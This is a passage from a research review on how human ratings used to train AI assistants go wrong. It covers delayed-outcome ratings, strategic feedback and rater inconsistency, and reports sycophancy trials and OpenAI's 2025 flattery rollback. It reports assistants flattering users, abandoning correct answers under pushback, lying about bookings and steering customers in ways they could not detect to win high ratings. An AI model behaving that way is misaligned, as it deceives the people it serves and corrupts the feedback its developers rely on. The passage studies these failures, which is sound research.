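In the main test, the assistant could see the features of three products and the customer could not. Buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. A customer who needed an 8K TV and paid $1,860 for one when the cheapest cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

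A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true score was −0.71. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the true score was higher, at 0.18. When the researchers simulated the outcomes with the assistant's own model instead of the much larger 70-billion-parameter one, the true score was still 0.12, which supports the claim that rough simulations are good enough. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

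Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with real people, which had not been done for either of the other two methods. They randomly assigned each of 200 participants to an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Each participant did a shopping task in an imaginary store, rated the assistant, learned whether the product met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again. The assistants' replies had been prepared in advance.

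| Training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True score | Regretted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants liked the two assistants about equally, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better one.

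The method corrects only for problems that the simulated outcome reveals. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on delayed ratings mentioned only a suitable model at $950, though another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the more expensive machine, found that the racks did adjust, and could not know about the cheaper one. This resembles the filtered booking assistant, which stopped lying and learned to steer people in ways they could not detect. When the rater saw the full details of all the products, the gap between satisfaction and true score narrowed further.

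Delayed ratings should help with false bookings, because a simulated traveller would arrive and find no reservation. They can also expose bad shopping advice, because the shopper's requirement stays the same after the purchase. They offer less protection against preference shift. A correctly simulated Bob would approve of his conversion afterwards, so delayed ratings have the same weakness as final reward.

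Liang and colleagues also checked their simulated customers against people. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the human majority every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. If the true rate of agreement were only 75%, all ten would still match about one time in 18. A majority vote also hides individual differences. If 2% of people were susceptible to flattery or false hope, a group of 30 would include fewer than one such person on average, and a single vote would not change the result.

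## Experiments on why people's choices and answers change

The simulated users in those training runs rated assistants as instructed, but real people decide for themselves what a rating is for, and many know that an algorithm learns from it. Someone may press "like" because they enjoy a song, or because they want the app to play more songs like it. In the second case the like is strategic feedback, meaning a choice or rating that people make to steer what a learning system does later.

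### A music player that did not learn

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to look for strategic feedback, as described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player picked songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

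At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm that would recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half only that the study was meant to learn what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. They told a third group only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

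People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The third group was about halfway between. People who expected recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent about a fifth less time on each song, as if hurrying to give the algorithm more to learn from. This effect on ratings was larger among people who often used music apps, who have more to gain from good recommendations.

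Cen and colleagues doubt that the results arose because participants guessed what the researchers hoped to see and acted accordingly. The group told about listening time used likes less, even though the researchers had not mentioned likes to them. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls such as pause and back, which no instruction mentioned. In addition, each person saw only one description of the study's purpose.

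The evidence from people who expected recommendations is the stronger of the two, because a participant who wanted to please the researchers could easily take a remark about listening time as a hint to leave the like button alone. Also, if people were changing their clicks to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered most to those who expected some. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of that. They suggest that people were drawing on habits from other apps. Some may also have been cooperating with researchers who wanted to learn their tastes. In either case, people's clicks depended on what they believed about the algorithm.

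After the sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to the algorithms on the platforms they use or hide things from them. ChatGPT classified 47% of the replies as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and the rest as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure because it varied a good deal over ten runs of the classification and the question itself gave examples of strategic behaviour.

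The reasons people gave are more useful. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs up, hoping to hear more punk. Another sometimes avoided liking a song they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. Others liked things at random so that the algorithm could not put them in a narrow category, or kept a separate account for links that friends sent.

### What a steering click is evidence of

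Pressing "like" doesn't make the current song better or worse, so someone who is thinking ahead will decide based on the songs the click will bring. Suppose 100 people hear that Blink-182 song. Thirty enjoy it, and another 30 dislike it but want more punk. If all 60 press "like", a model trained on the clicks will correctly predict that 60% of such listeners press "like", but it will overestimate how many enjoy the song by a factor of two.

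The 30 steering clicks are still decent evidence that those people want more punk, provided they are right about how the app works. But the clicks stop being good evidence when the app changes. If the developer switches to an algorithm that replays liked songs, it will use the old clicks to replay a song that half of the people who "liked" it can't stand.

Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender might receive more likes because its suggestions are worse and users work harder to correct it. In a randomised live test, this would look like a success. Steering can therefore raise approval even if nobody has left, changed their rating standards, formed new beliefs or come to want something different. An app could reduce the problem by offering one button for "I enjoyed this" and another for "play more like this", though some people would probably use both to steer.

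People also act on possibly mistaken beliefs about algorithms. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe AI particularly values analytical qualities. An employer who learned from such applications would partly be learning what applicants think AI values.

### Steering for other people's sake

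Some users want to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence others' feeds. Activists do this to promote work that they think an algorithm is suppressing.

This can improve the recommendations. In the mathematical model that Fedorova and colleagues analyse, a recommender with limited data learns the tastes of the majority and gives popular items to everyone. If enough majority users promote a niche item, the recommender learns enough about the minority to serve them better. The researchers tested this on data from the book website Goodreads by altering the records so that most fans of popular books had also added a niche title. Recommendations improved for readers in that niche, with very little loss of accuracy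 overall.

People will also give up money to teach an AI system how to behave. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to offers for splitting $10. They told 110 people that their responses would train an AI system they would face in a later session, and told another 103 nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, but the two groups responded alike to offers of $4 or more. In a second experiment, people training the AI also rejected unfair offers more often when only others would face it. The sacrifice was small. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost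 them at most 15 cents.

Whether these responses mislead the developer depends on what the AI is for. An AI that learns from them to predict which offers people will accept will underestimate how many accept unfair ones. But the responses may be better evidence than ordinary play if the AI has to make offers that people consider fair, since the participants were showing the AI how they thought it should behave.

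Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, also invited people back and told them that their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI earlier kept playing as they had while training it. The researchers call this a habit, so a developer can't restore people's ordinary behaviour just by announcing that data collection has ended.

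### Answers that change without any AI

People also change their answers when no system is trying to influence them and their answers don't affect what a system does. *Moral Change or Noise?* measures how often this happens when people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise the repeats. The main results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

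When a pair was repeated, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answering by coin toss would produce a rate of about 35%. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

The researchers then trained models to predict people's choices from their earlier ones. They compared people who answered consistently, and seemed to weigh the facts the same way each session, with people who did neither. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the inconsistent group. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

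Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person gives the opposite of their usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that correctly predicts every usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But for the inconsistent group, the error also grew with the number of questions since training, clearly so for three of the four sessions used for training. Steady random noise would not cause this, because it would affect early and late predictions equally. Either these people were gradually changing how they weighed the facts, or their answers were becoming more erratic. People with consistent answers also came to rely on fewer facts. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired.

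Participants in the study did not talk to an AI system, so this much change can happen without one. A developer who ignores this can easily mistake ordinary variation in people's answers for the assistant's influence. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users usually approve of warm replies, 40 usually don't, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 10% of the time. In the first round, 58 approve (54 of the 60 and 4 of the 40) and 42 do not. When they rate the same replies again, about 9 of those 42 will approve. A developer who followed up only with the 42 would think the assistant had changed the minds of about a fifth of them. But about 9 of the 58 who first approved will no longer do so, leaving total approval at 58.

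Totals are therefore safer than counts of people who changed their answers, but practice, tiredness and the news can shift totals too. To account for these, researchers need a randomly assigned comparison group that answers the same questions at the same times without the system.

The comparison group also has to fit the claim. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested whether personalisation makes an AI adviser more influential. After talking to a version with no personalisation, 26.7% of people reconsidered their rankings. That is a suitable baseline for the effect of personalisation, but probably too high for the effect of the AI as a whole, because the impersonal version also used persuasive techniques. Personalising the advice to people's context changed their decisions further, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI, so ratings alone would not have revealed the influence.

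### Scores with no preference behind them

Some changing answers may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks at people who scored an identical exchange more than once in PRISM, the public dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president. It examines 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average difference was 35, and one person scored the same routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion, and 14 to people forming one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. They judged this largely from the content of the exchanges, so the split is uncertain.

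A changed rating can't show a preference shift if there was no preference before. One remedy is to ask some questions twice and give less weight to raters who contradict themselves, but this can change the standard that the combined ratings reflect as well as reduce noise. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Consistent raters may have thought harder, but someone who scores almost everything at 100 will also look consistent.

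People can even defend a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online annotators picked the better of two AI replies and then explained why. Four times per annotator, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. They didn't object in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. Some probably noticed the swaps without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of them. Many of the paired replies may also have been about equally good, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing verdicts only 56% of the time.

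Unreliable verdicts are hard to detect after training. When Wu reversed 10% of the verdicts used to train a reward model, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell by less than one percentage point. A false report of what someone prefers can also alter the preference. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, swaps like these changed people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions.

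### Training people to answer as the model expects

If the way researchers ask questions affects the answers, they could ask in a way that suits the learning method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Any method that learns from comparisons has to assume a rule for how people's goals lead to their choices. For tasks with many steps, one common assumption is that people prefer whichever sequence has earned more reward so far. Another is that they prefer the sequence whose decisions give up less of the reward that could still have been obtained.

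Participants learned a delivery game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. Suppose one route makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, while the other makes three moves towards the goal. The first has the higher score so far, −2 points against −3, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal, so it will finish 5 points behind. Most people who understood the game would probably choose the second route. A learning method that assumed they were comparing the points earned so far might infer that they disliked coins.

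The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other and compared them with people they had not tried to influence. They also trained a reward model on each group's answers and checked how often each model led a program to play nearly as well as possible.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Answers fitted the intended rule better | Learned rewards led to better play |
|---|---|---|---|
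| Displayed each route's score under the rule | 39–43 | Both rules | Both rules |
| Taught the rule, then asked about the same game | 10 | Both rules | Decisions rule only |
| Taught the rule, then asked about a new game | 10 | Points rule only | Both rules |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Points rule, slightly | Both rules |

Displaying the scores is not practical outside an experiment, because the developer would need to know the rewards already. Rewording the question is the easiest option. The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", instead of which path people preferred. In another version of the game, with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, neither new wording had a statistically significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved people towards a rule that it was not meant to encourage. The groups were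 small, and the researchers judged the last column of the table from graphs, without a statistical test.

The case for influencing raters is that a method based on a wrong assumption about them will produce wrong conclusions, however much data it has. No wording is neutral, so developers who don't choose how to influence raters will do so by accident. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they changed only how people turned their goals into answers. They suggest collecting answers under several rules, because the answers under each rule give different information. For example, comparing outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

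But the goals stayed fixed because the researchers had assigned them. Someone judging an assistant's advice on a family quarrel has no assigned goal and may be forming an opinion while answering. Training that person to apply a rule could give them the opinion as well as a way to express it, and the habits that people formed while training an AI to be fair suggest that the effect could last. The training could also remove objections that the rule doesn't cover. For example, a rater who has learned to score only whether advice achieves the user's aim may stop marking down advice that is cruel to someone else.

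Training raters also makes their disagreement less useful as a check on the reward model. When untrained raters disagree with the model, the developer learns that the model's assumptions may be wrong. Raters who have learned those assumptions will disagree less, whether or not the assumptions are right. In the delivery game, people who were taught the points rule followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse play than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers could see this only because they knew the true rewards.

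For now, the results apply mainly to tasks with many steps. In most chatbot training, raters compare single replies, so the choice between the two rules makes little difference. For long tasks, training raters seems reasonable when they judge something others can check, such as whether a plan wastes time. When they judge what is worth wanting, a developer could leave a random group of raters untrained, fit a reward model to each group's answers, and see which model better predicts the choices people later make for themselves.

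## Randomised trials of assistants and what their users want

Friendly, flattering assistants could create their own demand if people favour them, if using them changes people, and if those changes make people want more of the same. Each condition needs its own evidence. Ratings given after one conversation can support the first. To show that an assistant changed its users, researchers have to assign people to different versions at random and question them again later. Several teams have done this in trials lasting five days to four weeks.

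### What people favour

On one Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to agree or disagree with them. The table gives the estimated effect of agreement, in points on a seven-point scale.

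| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable AI more, by 6 to 9% in the first and third experiments. A friendly, human-sounding tone made no clear difference to how people rated a reply's quality or how right they felt, which suggests they were responding to the agreement itself.

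But the supportive replies were compared with harsh ones. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, the disagreeing GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have enjoyed the support or disliked the condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and add that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

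Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral version of an assistant by adding a second step that removed validating language from the model's replies. In one of their five studies, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, against 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% preferred a version that didn't flatter them, so a developer who trained one assistant on everyone's choices would move it away from what this group wanted.

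Making an assistant more sycophantic than usual may not improve users' ratings of it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic persona, a strongly sycophantic persona, and an "objective" persona told to put accuracy before agreement. After discussing policy questions, 200 participants rated the objective persona 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the other versions for respect on a five-point scale, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ reliably. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The ordinary model was also already fairly sycophantic, matching the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time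 on tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

The versions differed far more in accuracy. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to a factual question, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. A developer who chose by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version and had little reason to prefer the ordinary version to the strongly sycophantic one. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so their results don't show whether these participants would have preferred wrong answers. The versions also differed in tone, not just in how much they agreed with users. In a separate study, 198 people improved their emails by similar amounts whichever version gave them feedback.

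### Making one model more or less friendly

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a model's friendliness across five settings and followed people for a month. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that can be added to these activations. Adding it makes the model more "relationship-seeking", so that it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. The settings ranged from −1 (the most distant) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (the friendliest).

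A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override such an instruction by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy, and gave half of them a version that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

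After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a friendly version (+0.5 or +1) gave engagement ratings 11 points higher than people with a distant version (−0.5 or −1). By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the distant ones had risen by 0.19. The friendly versions scored only 0.2 points higher for helpfulness on average (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), and this difference did not change reliably during the month.

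Kirk and colleagues infer that short-term ratings, which developers usually train on, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Their figures support this for the size of the advantage, but the friendly versions were still ahead after 20 sessions, so a developer who waited would have ranked them the same way. The timing matters more if friendliness has a drawback. If a friendly version made more mistakes and users marked it down by 6 points for them, it would win by 5 points on first-session ratings but lose by 2 points on ratings from the twentieth session.

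The distant versions were also colder than Llama's normal behaviour, so the 11-point gap is not a comparison with an ordinary assistant. Part of the change over the month came from people getting used to a manner few products have.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a steering setting of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the model was most effusive, so people didn't want as much friendliness as possible. This fits Naveed and Fain's result that extra sycophancy didn't improve ratings. The steering vector also raised Llama's scores on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

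Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking in commercial models. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28 on the trial's scale, so the industry was approaching the level that people in the trial liked best. The trend could come from training on short-term ratings or from companies deciding that a warmer product would sell, and the scores don't show which.

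### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can enjoy the game less than before and still feel pulled back to it. Kirk and colleagues asked whether something similar happens with friendly AI. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that their conversations with the AI had finished.

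People with friendly versions scored 6 points higher on this than people with distant ones. Distress rose in every group, by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendly versions. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the friendly versions.

Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both access to the model and a job paying £12 an hour. The prospect of losing the job could also have made them a little sad. That can't explain the difference between randomly assigned groups, but it could explain much of the general rise. Sadness that something has ended is also only a rough measure of a drive to do it again.

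At the end, the researchers also measured whether participants would give up unpaid time to say goodbye to the assistant. After telling participants that the servers would shut down, they let them either finish at once or stay for a goodbye. In all, 44% said goodbye. The odds of this were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random. Within the month-long trial, people with friendly versions were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did.

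Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and distress had gone up or down. For 23% of them, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as displaying signals of dependency formation. That figure counts any change, however small, and is below the 28% expected by chance if the two changes were unrelated, since distress rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%.

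The differences between groups are more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a friendly version instead of policy with a distant one, about one more did.

Growing attachment would be no cause for concern if people were returning to something that did them good. Conversations with the friendly versions left people in a slightly better mood, but this advantage shrank over the month. Four weeks with a friendly version made no discernible difference on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. For emotional health, the confidence interval was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out anything but a tiny average benefit or harm relative to a distant version. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month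 with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

### How use changes people

Cheng and colleagues found larger changes after a single conversation. People whose AI agreed with them felt more clearly in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. These are changes in what people believed about one conflict, not in what they wanted from an assistant. The researchers measured the changes straight away, so they may have faded within a day. The AI in the comparison group condemned people's behaviour, so it is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people feel more in the right and how much from criticism making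 them feel less so.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral version that avoids that problem, and they found smaller effects. In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that making that person understand would take slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations). The paper's full title says that human interaction comes to feel more effortful "over time", but the researchers measured expected effort only after this single conversation.

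Their three-week trial assigned 1,364 Americans to 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which means a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ reliably in how much time they spent with others or how well they felt other people understood them.

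Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Three weeks of flattery on a lower-risk topic, such as recipes, would presumably have less effect.

People can also change because they are getting used to an assistant of any kind. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looks at how often people in a three-week sycophancy trial asked the AI subjective personal questions. The trends did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, balanced and challenging groups (p = 0.99). The rise was significant only within the sycophantic group, but this doesn't show that flattery made people more dependent, because two similar rises can fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

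*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from a trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The researchers varied whether the AI had information about the person, either from earlier conversations or from a long questionnaire. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than this personalisation did. Because everyone in the trial used an AI, comparing the versions can't reveal changes that all of them cause. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect such changes because their trial included a group without an AI.

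Some of the changes were in beliefs about AI itself. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people with Kirk and colleagues' friendly versions rated their assistant 14 points higher after a month than people with distant versions did. They also scored 5 points higher on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings, though most participants still thought it was not. A single session had no detectable effect on those answers a month later. Someone who thinks an assistant has feelings may hesitate to give it a thumbs down.

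### Whether use raises later demand

Kirk and colleagues asked participants at the start and end of the month how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. After adjusting for their first answers, people with friendly versions ended up 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with distant ones. People who discussed emotional matters ended up 7.5 points higher than people who discussed policy. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. This is fairly good evidence that the kind of assistant people use affects what they later want. It doesn't show how much of the 5.8-point gap came from friendly versions attracting people and how much from distant ones putting them off.

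In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, participants rated each week, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the AI and from people close to them. They preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. Participants could have given these answers because they liked the sycophantic version better from the first week, even if their demand for AI advice never grew. The question was about the chatbot each person had been using, and the difference appeared early and then persisted.

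Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested the claim more directly. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

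Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. The paper also reports how many people had chosen each partner beforehand, and comparing the results with those figures suggests a different emphasis.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

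Most of the gap comes from people who wanted AI less after talking to a stranger for five minutes. The stranger turned out to be less judgmental than they had expected. Among people who talked to an AI for five minutes, demand for AI rose by only about 2 points on net, though larger changes in both directions may have largely cancelled out.

A 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues, run with OpenAI, gives stronger support for the claim about demand. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Among the 981 people analysed, the share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing an AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal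 group and 9.5 points in the free-choice group, but fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. A general drift in people's answers over the month would not explain this difference, because it should have affected all three groups.

The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the researchers excluded many who skipped tasks or surveys, so the result describes those who kept participating. It also doesn't show what changed in them. In the five-minute experiments, people rated an AI's emotional support about a point higher after trying it than they had expected to. Someone who discovers that an AI is a better listener than she thought may choose it more often without changing what she wants from a listener. Her preferences would have shifted if she had come to want a different kind of listener, such as one who never disagrees. None of these trials clearly separates a change in what people believe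 about AI from a change in what they want.

### Paid to keep talking

No team retrained its assistant on the participants' ratings, so the trials test the steps of the loop separately. The teams also assigned people to an assistant and paid them to use it. Assignment prevents lonely or enthusiastic people from choosing the friendliest version and distorting the comparison. But participants came to like Kirk and colleagues' distant versions over 20 sessions that they had agreed to attend, and without payment many might have left after the first session, before their opinion changed.

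People who choose an AI companion may respond more strongly than people who are assigned one. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only people who had wanted an AI rated conversations with one clearly higher than conversations with a person. The averages in these trials could therefore understate the effects on keen users, who are also the most likely to leave ratings.

A four-week trial can detect a change but is too short to show where it ends. If the engagement gap in Kirk and colleagues' trial had kept closing at the same pace, it would have disappeared at about session 31, in the seventh week, but it could equally have levelled off at 3 points. The month-long driving trials also ended while some drivers' habits were still changing.

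Almost all the results about demand rely on what people said they would do. Someone who tells a researcher that she will probably seek AI companionship may never do so, and Shi and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The goodbye task was the only test of attachment in which participants had to give anything up, and the difference between friendly and distant versions was least clear in that task.

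### When to ask for ratings

To learn how much people will enjoy an assistant after a month, a developer should not rely on first impressions. The simplest change is to collect ratings again after several weeks. The developer could assign a random sample of new users to different versions of the assistant and pay them to rate it later, even if they have stopped using it.

Asking users later corrects some measures and makes others worse. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, asking later about engagement would have reduced the advantage of the friendly versions, but asking later about companionship would have increased it, because a month of sessions had a lasting effect on the answers and one session did not. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks, so asking late whether they felt understood would have favoured that AI more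 than asking early. Developers who train on return visits or time spent have the same problem. These measures probably reflect wanting more than liking, so an assistant that people enjoy less but miss more could keep scoring well.

Asking users separately about helpfulness would be more useful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendliness did not raise helpfulness ratings early or late. However, Wen and colleagues found that people can misjudge whether an answer is correct. If a user asks for advice on a quarrel, a developer could ask them a few weeks later whether the two people are on speaking terms again. This applies the idea behind Liang and colleagues' delayed ratings to real outcomes. It would catch some bad advice, though a user who never apologised can't know what an apology would have achieved.

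The developer could also ask people before their first conversation how much they would like to rely on an AI for company or advice. After a month, it could repeat the question and ask which answer they stand by.

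## Evidence from assistants in public use

The assistants in those trials stayed the same while people used them, and the researchers paid people to keep coming back. In public use, developers retrain assistants on users' feedback, and people can leave when they like. Assistants therefore learn from people whose behaviour they change, but companies rarely publish experiments on this. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts and from conversation records that lack a proper comparison group.

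### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

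Invented scores can show how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. The frank reply scores higher overall as long as thumbs ratings carry less than 40% of the total weight. If three changes each move 15% of the total weight to thumbs ratings, any one or two of them leave the frank reply ahead, but all three bring the weight to 45%, and training then favours the flattering reply.

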